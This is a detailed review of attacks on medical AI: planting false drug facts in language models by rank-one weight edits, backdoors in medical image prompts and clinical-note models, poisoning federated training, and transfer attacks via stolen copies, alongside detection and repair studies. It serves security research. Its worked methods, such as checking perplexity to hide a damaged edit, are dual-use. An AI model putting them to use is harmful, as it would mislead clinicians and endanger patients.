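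The method relies on the view that language models store facts as pairs of keys and values. Each layer contains a small network with two matrices. The first turns the model's representation of the text so far into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which helps determine the next word. On this view, when the text is about insulin, the key identifies insulin and the value contains the facts the layer stores about it.

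Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The value (1, 0) means "treats high blood sugar" and (0, 1) means "treats low blood sugar". Insulin's key is (1, 0), and the key for glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, is (0, 1). The layer gets both right with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker who wants the layer to say that insulin treats low blood sugar needs a new matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The value has to change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding that change only along insulin's key gives

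$$W^* = W + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Insulin's key now gives the false output (0, 1), while glucagon's key still gives its correct output, also (0, 1). The edit is rank-one because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

An edit causes side effects when keys overlap. Metformin, a diabetes drug, might have the key (0.8, 0.6). The original layer turns it into (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to "treats high blood sugar". The edited layer turns it into (0, 1.4), so the edit has also corrupted a fact about metformin.

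The full formula reduces such side effects by taking into account the other keys the layer often sees, which the matrix C summarises. With v′ as the false value, the edited matrix is

$$W^* = W + \frac{(v' - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying by k shows that the edited layer returns exactly v′ for the chosen key. The paper defines C using only that key, but such a matrix has no inverse when the key has more than one number, so in practice C must come from many keys. The two-dimensional example has too few dimensions to protect both glucagon and metformin, but a real layer has thousands, so an edit can leave most other facts unchanged.

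The attacker still has to find a v′ that produces the desired words. Han and colleagues start from the true value and use gradients to find a change that makes the false statement as likely as possible. This resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the change is made inside the model and stays there for every later user.

According to the abstract, the edit manipulates just 1.1% of the weights. In GPT-J, one of the models tested, the edited matrix is 4,096 by 16,384, which is about 67 million of the model's 6 billion parameters. The 1.1% is therefore the share of weights in the matrix that the edit can change, and the attacker doesn't have to choose each one separately.

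### Testing 1,025 false facts

Han and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-J, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Meditron-7B, the medical model that Jahan and Sun later copied. They used GPT-4o to help write 1,025 biomedical statements, each with a true and a false ending, and reworded prompts and questions on related topics. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement.

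After an edit, the true ending became less likely and the false one much more likely. The same happened with reworded prompts, so the model had not just memorised one sentence. The paper reports averages "after each attack", which suggests the team edited one fact at a time. If so, the experiment shows that an attacker can plant any one of 1,025 false facts, but not that one model can hold all of them without damage.

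A test based on US medical licensing questions is harder to interpret. The team wrote false statements related to 1,048 questions and found that the edited Llama-3 gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time. A different answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the original model also made mistakes. The researchers report no comparison with harmless edits, which might also have changed some answers.

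To check for wider damage, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. It stayed the same after the attack, as one would expect from a narrow edit, because few words in a general text depend on what insulin treats. Rank-one edits do sometimes raise perplexity, however. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that their edits barely changed the perplexity of Llama-3.2 (9.46 to 9.59) but raised that of GPT-2 XL, an older model, from 17.8 to 44.5. In extreme cases, a single edit wrecked the model. An attacker can avoid uploading a visibly damaged model by checking its perplexity first.

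Han and colleagues also compared their rank-one edit with fine-tuning one layer on the false statement. The edit planted the statement more reliably, including when prompts were reworded, carried over better to related questions and disturbed fewer unrelated answers. Fine-tuning of this kind is a poor stand-in for data poisoning, which is how they present it. An attacker who publishes vaccine misinformation spreads it over thousands of varied articles that train every layer, while Han and colleagues trained one layer of a finished model on one statement. The result shows that editing is the better tool for someone who already has the weights.

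The models were all smaller than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger ones might respond differently.

### Does the model believe the false fact?

Both lines of research describe models that have absorbed misinformation, but they measure this with simple tests. *Layer of Truth* (2025) defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false ending to the same prompt, which is close to Han and colleagues' main test. A model that prefers the false ending might still not use the false fact when reasoning about something else.

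Han and colleagues argue that a model uses a false fact planted in its weights. After they edited GPT-J to treat a blood-pressure drug as a diabetes treatment, it repeated the mistake in several contexts. Across the full test set, the edited models' text became more similar to the false statements. Similarity is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because a model that mentions diabetes whenever it sees the drug's name would also score well.

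Holmov and colleagues found that rank-one edits send an unusually strong signal to the later layers, which suppresses the original fact without erasing it. To test this, they looked for one set of weights that many different edits depend on. Setting 10% of the edited layer's weights in GPT-2 XL to zero restored the original answer for 82% of edits that had not been used to choose those weights. The figure was 79% for Llama-3.2 and 68% for Qwen-2.5. Deleting weights would be unlikely to restore a fact that an edit had overwritten. They argue that this suppression also explains why edited models often fail to update related facts.

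False training text can have a similarly uneven effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each false fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. When the researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities, the answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements.

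Wrong decisions rose by more than that. For Gemma-2-9B, the false capital came up 10.3 points more often, but the share of correct choices fell by 26.4 points. A mixture of answers based on the true and false capitals can point to a third city unrelated to either. A medical version of this error would be hard to trace, because the false fact might not appear in the wrong decision.

The direct test also missed some of the damage. With 500 statements for each fact, Qwen2.5-1.5B's decisions switched from the true capital to the false one on 18 boards. On 12 of those boards, the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. A hospital could therefore approve a model after testing it on individual drug facts and still get bad decisions from it.

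Tian and Rizoiu also show why a falling benchmark score isn't a reliable warning. One model lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on false capitals, but training on true capitals caused nearly the same loss. The difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

### Finding and undoing an edit

Han and colleagues suggest checking a downloaded model's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. This check works when a hospital wants an exact copy of an official release. It doesn't help with a model that someone has openly fine-tuned, because the hash would differ anyway. It also wouldn't reveal poisoned training text, because the official release would already contain the false medical fact.

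Without an official copy, the hospital has to look for signs of editing in the model itself. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that uses the model's internal activity and output probabilities to judge whether a given fact is an edit. Rank-one edits are easy to detect because they make the model unusually confident. The classifier reached an F1 of up to 98% on them, but as little as 53.6% on edits made by another method, MEND. After training on edits to the original models, it also worked on instruction-tuned versions.

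Using the classifier requires knowing which editing method the attacker used and supplying the facts to check. Its best result was 98.6% precision and 97.4% recall. If half of the test facts were edits, the false alarm rate was about 1.4%. At that rate, a hospital checking 100,000 medical facts for a single edit would get about 1,400 false alarms.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, recovered part of a planted fact without needing a list of suspected false facts. They trained part of a model to read an edited matrix and name the object the attacker had planted, such as the false city in a statement about where a company is based. For rank-one edits, it named the right object 99.4% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96.5% on Llama-3 8B and 91.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. An investigator would first have to make hundreds of practice edits to the same kind of model. Knowing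 the object narrows the search for the false statement but doesn't identify the whole statement.

The same study found a way to undo edits without knowing anything about them. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them from largest to smallest. A rank-one edit has to be strong to override the original fact, so it tends to show up in the largest pieces. Removing those pieces restored the original output for 94% of edits on GPT-2 XL, about 80% on GPT-J and Llama-3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. Youssef and colleagues found that removing the pieces did not harm Llama-3's performance on six general language tests.

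A developer may also have made legitimate edits, such as updating a guideline, and removing the largest pieces can erase those too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues instead shrink selected parts of each piece in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). In a test on GPT-2 XL, their method left the model's answers unchanged for 74% of the edits they wanted to keep, compared with only 21% when removing whole pieces. However, the method assumes someone has already identified the harmful edits.

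These detection and reversal studies used general facts about people, places and products. A false drug interaction may be harder to find because the planted term could be an ordinary medical one rather than an out-of-place city.

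## Hiding a trigger in a medical image model

A backdoor has no obvious effect until its trigger appears in an input. The attacker therefore has to act twice, first during training to plant the backdoor, and later to put the trigger into the image or record of a patient they want the model to misjudge. A false medical fact planted in a language model, by contrast, can appear in any answer on that subject, including the answers a hospital gets when it tests the model.

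### Training one model to do two things

Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, express the attacker's training objective as two losses added together. Without the weights that balance them, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y)\big)$$

Here D_c is the set of clean images, D_p is a much smaller poisoned set, and θ is the weights of the model f. The function B adds the trigger to an image, and η(y) is the label the attacker wants instead of the correct label y. Minimising the first sum makes the model accurate on clean images, and minimising the second makes it give the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

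Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on 200 X-rays. The numbers below are invented.

| Test images | Clean model: correct | Backdoored model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 healthy, no trigger | 92 | 92 |
| 100 with pneumonia, no trigger | 90 | 89 |
| The same 100 with pneumonia, trigger added | 89 | 3 |

The hospital has no triggered images, so it sees only that the backdoored model got 181 of 200 right, one fewer than the clean model would have. Testing 20,000 ordinary X-rays wouldn't help, because none would contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless too, since even a 24-by-24-pixel black-and-white square has 2⁵⁷⁶ possible patterns.

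### A prompt that nobody can read

Hanif and colleagues attacked foundation models that link images to text. These models have an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a tissue sample, the model compares the image's list with the lists for phrases such as "a histopathology image of a tumour" and picks the phrase whose list points in the most similar direction (the highest cosine similarity).

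The wording of these phrases affects accuracy, so developers often use prompt learning. They replace the words around the class name with a few tokens, which are lists of numbers, and train these tokens on a small set of labelled images while keeping both encoders frozen. A hospital can't read the resulting prompt to check for suspicious instructions, as it could with a written one.

An invented example shows how a prompt can contain a backdoor. Suppose the image encoder turns tumour images into (1, 0, 0), normal images into (0, 1, 0), and tumour images with the trigger into (0.6, 0, 0.8). A prompt without a backdoor puts the text for "tumour" at (1, 0, 0) and the text for "normal" at (0, 1, 0). A tumour image with the trigger then scores 0.6 for "tumour" and 0 for "normal", so the model classifies it correctly.

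The attacker leaves both encoders unchanged and uses a poisoned prompt to move "normal" to (0, 0.6, 0.8). Ordinary tumours still score 1 for "tumour" and 0 for "normal", and ordinary normal images score 0 for "tumour" and 0.6 for "normal", so both keep their correct labels. But a triggered tumour now scores 0.6 for "tumour" and 0.64 for "normal", so the model classifies it as normal.

BAPLe's trigger combines a visible patch in the bottom-left corner, made to resemble the markers often found on medical images, with faint noise over the whole image. The attacker learns the noise along with the prompt, adjusting both at each training step and then limiting the noise to 8/255 per pixel.

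Hanif and colleagues imagine a hospital that sends a few labelled images to an outside company and asks for a prompt suited to its task. A dishonest company could return a poisoned prompt. *BAPLe++*, a follow-up study by Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), adds a second route, in which the attacker uploads the poisoned prompt to a public repository such as Hugging Face.

### How well the attack works

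Hanif and colleagues trained each prompt on 32 images per class. For Kather, a collection of bowel-tissue images in nine classes, that makes 288 images, and they report poisoning eight of them. They call this a 5% poison rate, but it is actually 2.8%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because in their tests on Kather with the pathology model PLIP, the trigger worked on 95.2% of images at a 3% rate and 99.9% at 5%. At 1%, it worked on only 58.6%.

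The patch alone worked on 82.8% of images, the noise alone on 93.7%, and the two together on 99.9%. Making the patch larger made the attack noticeable, because accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% with the 24-by-24 patch to 70.1% with a 32-by-32 patch.

BAPLe needs only eight poisoned images, but the small number matters less than it may seem. A dishonest company controls the whole training run, so it could poison as many images as it liked until accuracy on clean images suffered. Someone who could only slip eight altered images into a hospital's own dataset couldn't use BAPLe as published, because the attack adjusts the noise during training.

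Khan and colleagues repeated the attack on four foundation models, testing MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three chest X-ray datasets and PLIP and QuiltNet on three pathology datasets. The trigger worked on 82% to 100% of images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most three percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was MedCLIP on the MIMIC X-rays, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%. A hospital could notice a loss that large only if it had an untampered prompt for comparison.

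Some detectors look for poisoned images that form a tight cluster in a model's internal representations. Khan and colleagues found no such cluster. They suggest that the attack works partly through the text prompt, so the image representations don't need to converge on the target class.

### Does the backdoor work in another model?

A prompt learned for one model might end up in another, especially if people share prompts publicly. Khan and colleagues took the prompt p_s and noise δ_s learned on a source model and used them unchanged on a target model. They compared the results with those for a prompt p_t and noise δ_t learned on the target itself:

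$$\text{CAD} = \text{CA}(p_t) - \text{CA}(p_s) \qquad \text{BAD} = \text{BA}(p_t,\delta_t) - \text{BA}(p_s,\delta_s)$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the target model's accuracy on clean images. Backdoor accuracy (BA) is the share of triggered images to which it gives the attacker's label, excluding images that truly belong to that class. A clean accuracy difference (CAD) near zero means the target model classifies clean images about as accurately with the borrowed prompt as with its own. A backdoor accuracy difference (BAD) near zero means the trigger works about as well as one made for the target.

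Backdoors learned on MedCLIP still worked about nine times in ten on BioMedCLIP, based on a BAD below 0.1 and a success rate of at least 99.6% for attacks made directly for BioMedCLIP. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, which may be because BioMedCLIP is an easier target. When Hanif and colleagues poisoned prompts using an ordinary fixed patch, the attack worked on 94% to 100% of images with BioMedCLIP but only 28% to 51% with MedCLIP.

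Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet was about equally strong in both directions but varied by dataset. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was near zero. But CAD was substantial on DigestPath, so the transferred prompt also made the target model worse at its ordinary task. A hospital that checked accuracy before using the prompt might reject it for that reason, even without suspecting a backdoor.

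### Repairing the prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a repair, DePLe, for a hospital that has a suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images. The hospital doesn't need to know the trigger. It trains a new prompt to minimise

$$L_{ce} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\| f_T(t'_i) - f_T(t_i) \big\|^2$$

L_ce is the classification loss on the clean images, and c is the number of classes. For each class, the text encoder f_T turns the new prompt's text, t_i, and the suspect prompt's text, t′_i, into vectors of length 1. The second term measures the squared distance between these vectors, which ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 4 when they point in opposite directions. Subtracting this term favors new prompts that are farther from the suspect one.

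The researchers compared DePLe with four ways of processing each image before the model classifies it. Gaussian blur smooths the image, JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing filters out small variations, and pixel deflection swaps random pixels for nearby ones. For each kind of image, the table shows the average result across the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Defence | X-rays: trigger works | X-rays: clean accuracy | Pathology: trigger works | Pathology: clean accuracy |
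|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 62.3% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 69.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| JPEG compression | 67.2% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 80.7% |
| Feature squeezing | 77.8% | 61.7% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| Pixel deflection | 50.9% | 40.9% | 77.4% | 53.4% |
| DePLe | 30.9% | 63.1% | 48.2% | 90.4% |

DePLe was the best defence on average, but its results varied widely. The trigger still worked on 5.1% of images for MedCLIP on the COVID X-rays and on 66.6% for QuiltNet on Kather, where JPEG compression lowered the rate to 45.3%. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the QuiltNet figure, because the repaired model was 96.2% accurate across nine classes and so would put an image in any particular wrong class only about 0.5% of the time.

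The remaining effect probably comes from the noise. DePLe's new prompt was trained without the trigger, but the image encoder hasn't changed, and noise optimised against that encoder may still work as an ordinary adversarial example. BAPLe would then be partly a backdoor and partly an input-level attack. Testing the trigger on a prompt trained only on clean data would show how much of the effect comes from the noise alone, but neither study reports that test.

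The same test would show whether DePLe is worth using, because a hospital with enough clean labelled images to repair a suspect prompt could instead discard it and train its own. Khan and colleagues trained a prompt without the distance term and report that it lacked DePLe's improvement in clean accuracy, but they don't report how often the trigger worked on it. They did not test attackers who know about DePLe and plan around it, which they leave to future work.

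### A few letters in a clinical note

Adding a trigger to text can be much easier than adding invisible noise to a scan. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) attacked models that read intensive-care notes and predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They inserted a short string of letters into some training notes from MIMIC-III and changed those notes' labels. They also added a loss that made some of the model's attention heads, which determine how much weight each word gets, concentrate on the trigger.

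They tested four versions of BERT, an older kind of language model. The trigger worked 88% to 91% of the time. On clean notes, the models' AUC changed by at most 0.03. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time, both in making the model predict survival for patients who died and in making it predict death for patients who survived. The first result is weaker evidence that the trigger works. Only 359 of the 3,107 test stays ended in death, so a model that always predicted survival would be 88.4% accurate. The backdoored model was 89.5% accurate on clean notes, so it made about 326 errors. If nearly all of those were missed deaths, the model would have predicted survival for about 90% of the patients who died even without the trigger.

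The result for survivors is much more convincing. That model made about 339 errors on clean notes, so even if all of them were false predictions of death, it wrongly predicted death for only about 12% of the 2,748 survivors. The trigger raised the rate to about 90%.

Anyone who can write in the patient's record could type the trigger. The attacker has to choose a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary notes, or the backdoor will activate by accident and may attract attention. One of the paper's example triggers, "cf", is also an abbreviation for cystic fibrosis.

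*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two detectors for backdoored language models. One searches for words that capture an unusual share of the model's attention, and the other examines the model's output scores. But the dissertation reports that a backdoor planted with an attention loss can leave overall attention patterns that are hard to distinguish from a clean model's.

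### One hospital among several

A hospital can also plant a backdoor in a model that it trains jointly with others. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, describe a typical round. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, each trains it on its own patients and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. The usual method is a weighted average:

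$$P^{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,P_k$$

P_k is the weights returned by hospital k, n_k is its number of training examples, and n is the total across all hospitals. A hospital with a fifth of the data has a fifth of the influence, but a dishonest one can offset this by multiplying its change to the weights by five before sending it. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, cite earlier work in which a single participant replaced the shared model this way and planted a backdoor in one round.

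In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger in a simulated federation of five sites training an image-text model. The table shows results at the strongest of three attack settings. FedAvg is the weighted average described above, and FedProx also discourages each site's model from moving far from the shared model.

| Images | Method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Trigger works |
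|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | FedAvg | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Organs on CT | FedProx | 76.1% | 60.7% | 45.7% |
| Bowel tissue | FedAvg | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Bowel tissue | FedProx | 75.5% | 76.1% | 53.6% |
| Kidney cells | FedAvg | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| Kidney cells | FedProx | 46.0% | 43.8% | 100% |

The FedAvg attacks, whose success rates near 100% Fime and colleagues emphasise, would be obvious because they severely reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. For kidney cells, accuracy was exactly 32.07% at all three attack settings, which suggests that the model gave every image the same label. If that was the attacker's label, the trigger would appear to work every time without having any effect. The FedProx results are more worrying because, for kidney cells, the trigger worked almost every time and clean accuracy fell by only about two points. However, that model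 was right less than half the time, which makes it a poor candidate for clinical use.

### Why federation hides the poison

A developer can ordinarily look through the training images for odd marks or wrong labels, but in a federation nobody can look at all the data, because the system is meant to keep it inside each hospital. Hatherley and colleagues call this "federation opacity" and argue that it creates a second black box around a model that is already hard to interpret.

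Each hospital can check its own data, but it may have too few examples to recognise a pattern. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, tested an existing poison detector on language models trained by ten sites, with a tenth of each site's data poisoned. For one combination of model and trigger, the detector found only 48.8% of the poisoned examples, and the trigger still worked 86.3% of the time. Their own method, in which the sites share numerical summaries of their data, found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples. All these tests used general text rather than medical records.

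In that study, all the sites were honest. The poison came from outsiders who supplied some of their data, so excluding dishonest sites would not have helped.

Secure aggregation protects patients' privacy but can make inspection even harder, because it encrypts hospitals' updates so that the server sees only their sum and can't check each one for poison. Without it, Raggio and colleagues could use a site's updates to tell whether a particular patient's scans were in its training data, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Secure aggregation reduced the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

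### What robust aggregation can do

Robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual updates, for example by using the median of each weight instead of the average. Suppose four equally large hospitals return 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.00 for the same weight, and the last hospital is dishonest. The average is 1.33, but the median is 0.115, so the extreme value has almost no effect. If the dishonest hospital returns 0.13 instead, the median and the average are both 0.115, and the update doesn't stand out. An attacker can try to make many such small changes over many rounds.

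Raggio and colleagues tested the median on a model that turns brain MRI scans into artificial CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres trained the model, and one added noise to its training images. This attack had no trigger and was meant to ruin the model for everyone. The table shows the average error in Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) on patients from a fifth centre that took no part in training.

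| Poisoned centre (patients) | 100% noise: average | 100% noise: median | 10% noise: average | 10% noise: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107.1 | 108.6 | 107.1 | 108.6 |
| A (15) | 192.3 | 115.2 | 110.9 | 110.6 |
| B (14) | 222.8 | 111.4 | 103.5 | 108.2 |
| C (21) | 623.7 | 124.3 | 119.0 | 108.9 |
| D (29) | 787.0 | 130.6 | 120.5 | 108.5 |

When a centre sent updates trained on pure noise, the median prevented most of the damage. The two centres with the most patients did the most harm under averaging, as expected from their larger weights. At 10% noise, the damage was much smaller and the median's advantage was less consistent. Raggio and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to the noise resembling ordinary differences between scanners. They warn that even a slight error in density could cause an unnoticed error in the radiation dose.

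A backdoor is harder to filter out than noise, because the attacker wants the model to work normally on clean images and can keep the malicious update close to those from honest participants. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that, in tests on everyday photographs, a simple trigger still worked 88.4% of the time under Multi-Krum, a defence that keeps the updates that most resemble one another. The same trigger worked 12.5% of the time under another defence, FLAME, but FLAME did far worse against other attacks. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, the IBA attack worked more than two thirds of the time against every defence on one photo collection.

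Many of these methods also assume that most participants are honest. *FAROS* (2026), for example, assumes this about the sites chosen in each round. Some methods need more sites than a small medical collaboration has. Raggio and colleagues could not use Krum because they had only four. Filtering can also discard useful information, since an honest hospital with unusual patients may send an unusual update.

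Even if a poisoned update gets through, the dishonest hospital still has to get the trigger into the images the model reads. It can easily add the trigger to its own patients' images, but other hospitals control their own scanners and files. To cause a chosen misdiagnosis elsewhere, the attacker needs an accomplice there, a way into that hospital's systems, or a trigger that a patient can carry into the scan.

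## How a stolen or poisoned model can lead to a wrong diagnosis

Copying a model harms its owner but doesn't change any patient's diagnosis. Papers on model stealing often argue that it leads to attacks that do change diagnoses. Shen and colleagues warn that an attacker could design an attack on a copied report generator, then use that attack to make the original produce fabricated medical information. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* claims more broadly that surrogate models yield highly transferable adversarial examples and may also leak private data. Raj and colleagues mention only a privacy risk, model inversion. None of the three papers measures the follow-on attack it warns about.

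### How an attack transfers

An adversarial example transfers if an attacker computes it on one model and it also fools another. With the surrogate's weights, the attacker can use the fast gradient sign method to alter an image so that the surrogate misclassifies it. They then send the altered image to the victim model, which may make the same mistake.

Suppose the victim is the four-pixel classifier from the earlier example, which has weights 2, −1, 1 and −3 and reports disease with a score of 0.3. The attacker's surrogate has weights 2, 0.5, 1 and −4 and also reports disease, with a score of 0.2. To reverse the surrogate's diagnosis, the attacker lowers the first three pixels by 0.05 and raises the fourth by the same amount. The surrogate's score falls to −0.175, but the victim's falls only to 0.05, because lowering the second pixel raises its score. Changing each pixel by 0.07 in the same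 directions would fool the victim too.

Model-stealing papers usually measure how often the two models agree, but that doesn't show how well attacks will transfer, since the two models here agreed on the original image. Even a surrogate that matches the victim poorly can be useful to an attacker. If all the victim's weights are the same size and the surrogate has the right sign for 60% of them, the attack moves the victim's score a fifth as far as it would with every sign right. For the large X-ray in the earlier example, that would be about 2 instead of 10.

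Outside medicine, researchers have carried out the whole sequence. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitutes on a classifier's labels for carefully chosen inputs, then testing the resulting attacks on commercial machine-learning platforms. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, depending on the models and data.

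Attacks designed to produce one particular wrong answer transfer less well than those where any wrong answer will do. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an attack on the image-recognition company Clarifai in which only 18% of the examples designed for a particular wrong answer transferred. This would matter for a model with many possible diagnoses, but not for one whose only outputs are yes and no.

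An attacker who can query the victim model may not need a copy of it. They can make small changes to an image, watch how the model's answers change, and work towards a wrong diagnosis. With a copy, they can do most of this offline and reuse the copy for other patients. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) combines the two approaches in a general method that trains a surrogate on the victim model's answers, then uses it to search for an adversarial example close to one chosen image.

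### What makes medical attacks transfer

Bortsova and colleagues tested transfer on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue. They used two common network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and split each training set into halves with no patients in common. The table lists the victim's AUC, so a lower number means a more successful attack. An AUC below 0.5 means the victim tends to rank healthy images as more suspicious than diseased ones.

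| Surrogate, compared with the victim | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both trained from scratch* | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| *Both pretrained on ImageNet* | | | |
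| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different design, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Different training data weakened the attack, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection. A different model design also weakened it, usually by more. Random noise of the same strength did almost no damage, so the attack depended on the pattern of the changes.

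Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, made attacks on the retinal and X-ray models much more effective. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained models keep some of the same features and so have similar boundaries between classes. Pretraining made attacks on the lymph-node models less effective and did not improve those models' accuracy.

A small private training set protected some victim models but not others. Retinal models trained from scratch on a tenth of the usual half-set lost almost no accuracy (0.61 to 0.60) under an attack from a surrogate trained on other patients. Pretrained retinal models were far more accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design. A hospital with little data has good reason to start from a pretrained model, but an attacker can download the same one.

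Pretraining does not always help the attacker, because a more accurate copy is not necessarily better for attacking the original. In tests on everyday objects, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that pretrained surrogates were about 5% more accurate, but worse for attacks meant to cause any mistake and better for attacks meant to cause a specific one.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested four convolutional networks (the older kind of image model) and three vision transformers (a newer kind) on four medical image collections. It reports that attacks transferred between convolutional networks 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair, and between transformers 91% to 93% of the time. Combining gradients from several surrogates raised the average success rate from about 81% to 92%. The study did not test transfer between the two families.

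We can learn little about diagnosis from these rates, because Curl and colleagues used models pretrained on ImageNet without training them on the medical images. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer is wrong afterwards, and a model that has never learned the diseases would usually be wrong anyway. This may explain their main finding that, among the transformers, success had almost no correlation (0.01) with the size of the change to the image, although the largest changes were 16 times the smallest. They conclude that success rates alone are a poor measure of robustness, but an attack that works equally well at any strength may have little effect on the model's answers.

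### The missing experiment

In Bortsova and colleagues' tests, the attacker never queries the victim model and trains the surrogate on correctly labelled images. A thief trains the surrogate on the victim's answers, which should bring its class boundaries closer to the victim's and even reproduce some of the victim's errors. But the thief may have to use a model design and images that differ from the victim's, and both differences weakened transfer in those tests. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

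No published study appears to have copied a medical model through queries and then measured how often attacks developed on the copy caused the original to misdiagnose patients. ADA-Steal comes closest, because it computes noise on the copy, adds it to images and sends them to the original model. However, those images are everyday photographs, and getting a model to describe an enlarged heart in a picture of a mushroom is much easier than making it miss a real one. Shen and colleagues also don't report how often the original model's text moved towards the target report.

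A useful experiment would attack the same victim model twice, once using a stolen copy and once using a model trained independently on public data. The difference in success would show how much the theft helped. It might not help at all against the gallbladder classifier, whose labelled training images are public. Stealing should help most when a company keeps its data and design secret, as Bortsova and colleagues recommend, because the victim model's outputs reveal some of that hidden information.

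### Can a copy reveal patients?

The best evidence on privacy comes from *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers, and notes that model stealing works in much the same way. It tests whether someone who has only the student can still tell if a given record was in the teacher's training data, an attack called membership inference.

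The attacker first trains many models of their own, half of them with the record in the training data and half without. They note the score that each model gives the record's correct label and fit a bell curve to each group. They then compare the score s from the model under attack with both curves:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(s)}{p_{\text{out}}(s)}$$

Suppose scores average 5 for models trained on the record and 3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 4.5 from the suspect model is then about 2.7 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not.

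Training a student model on a teacher's answers gave most, but not all, records some protection. One of the four datasets, Texas100, comes from hospital discharge records. For 5% of its records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points when the attacker targeted the student instead of the teacher, even though the student had never seen those records. Jagielski and colleagues showed that a teacher's answers about other examples can reveal whether a record was in its training data. In one case, predictions on ten other pictures, only two of them of birds, were enough to tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been used in training.

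The strongest version of this attack requires knowing which examples the student model learned from, which a thief would know because they chose them. But the thief must also already have the patient's record and enough similar data to train about 100 models. That may be impossible for a rare cancer at a single hospital.

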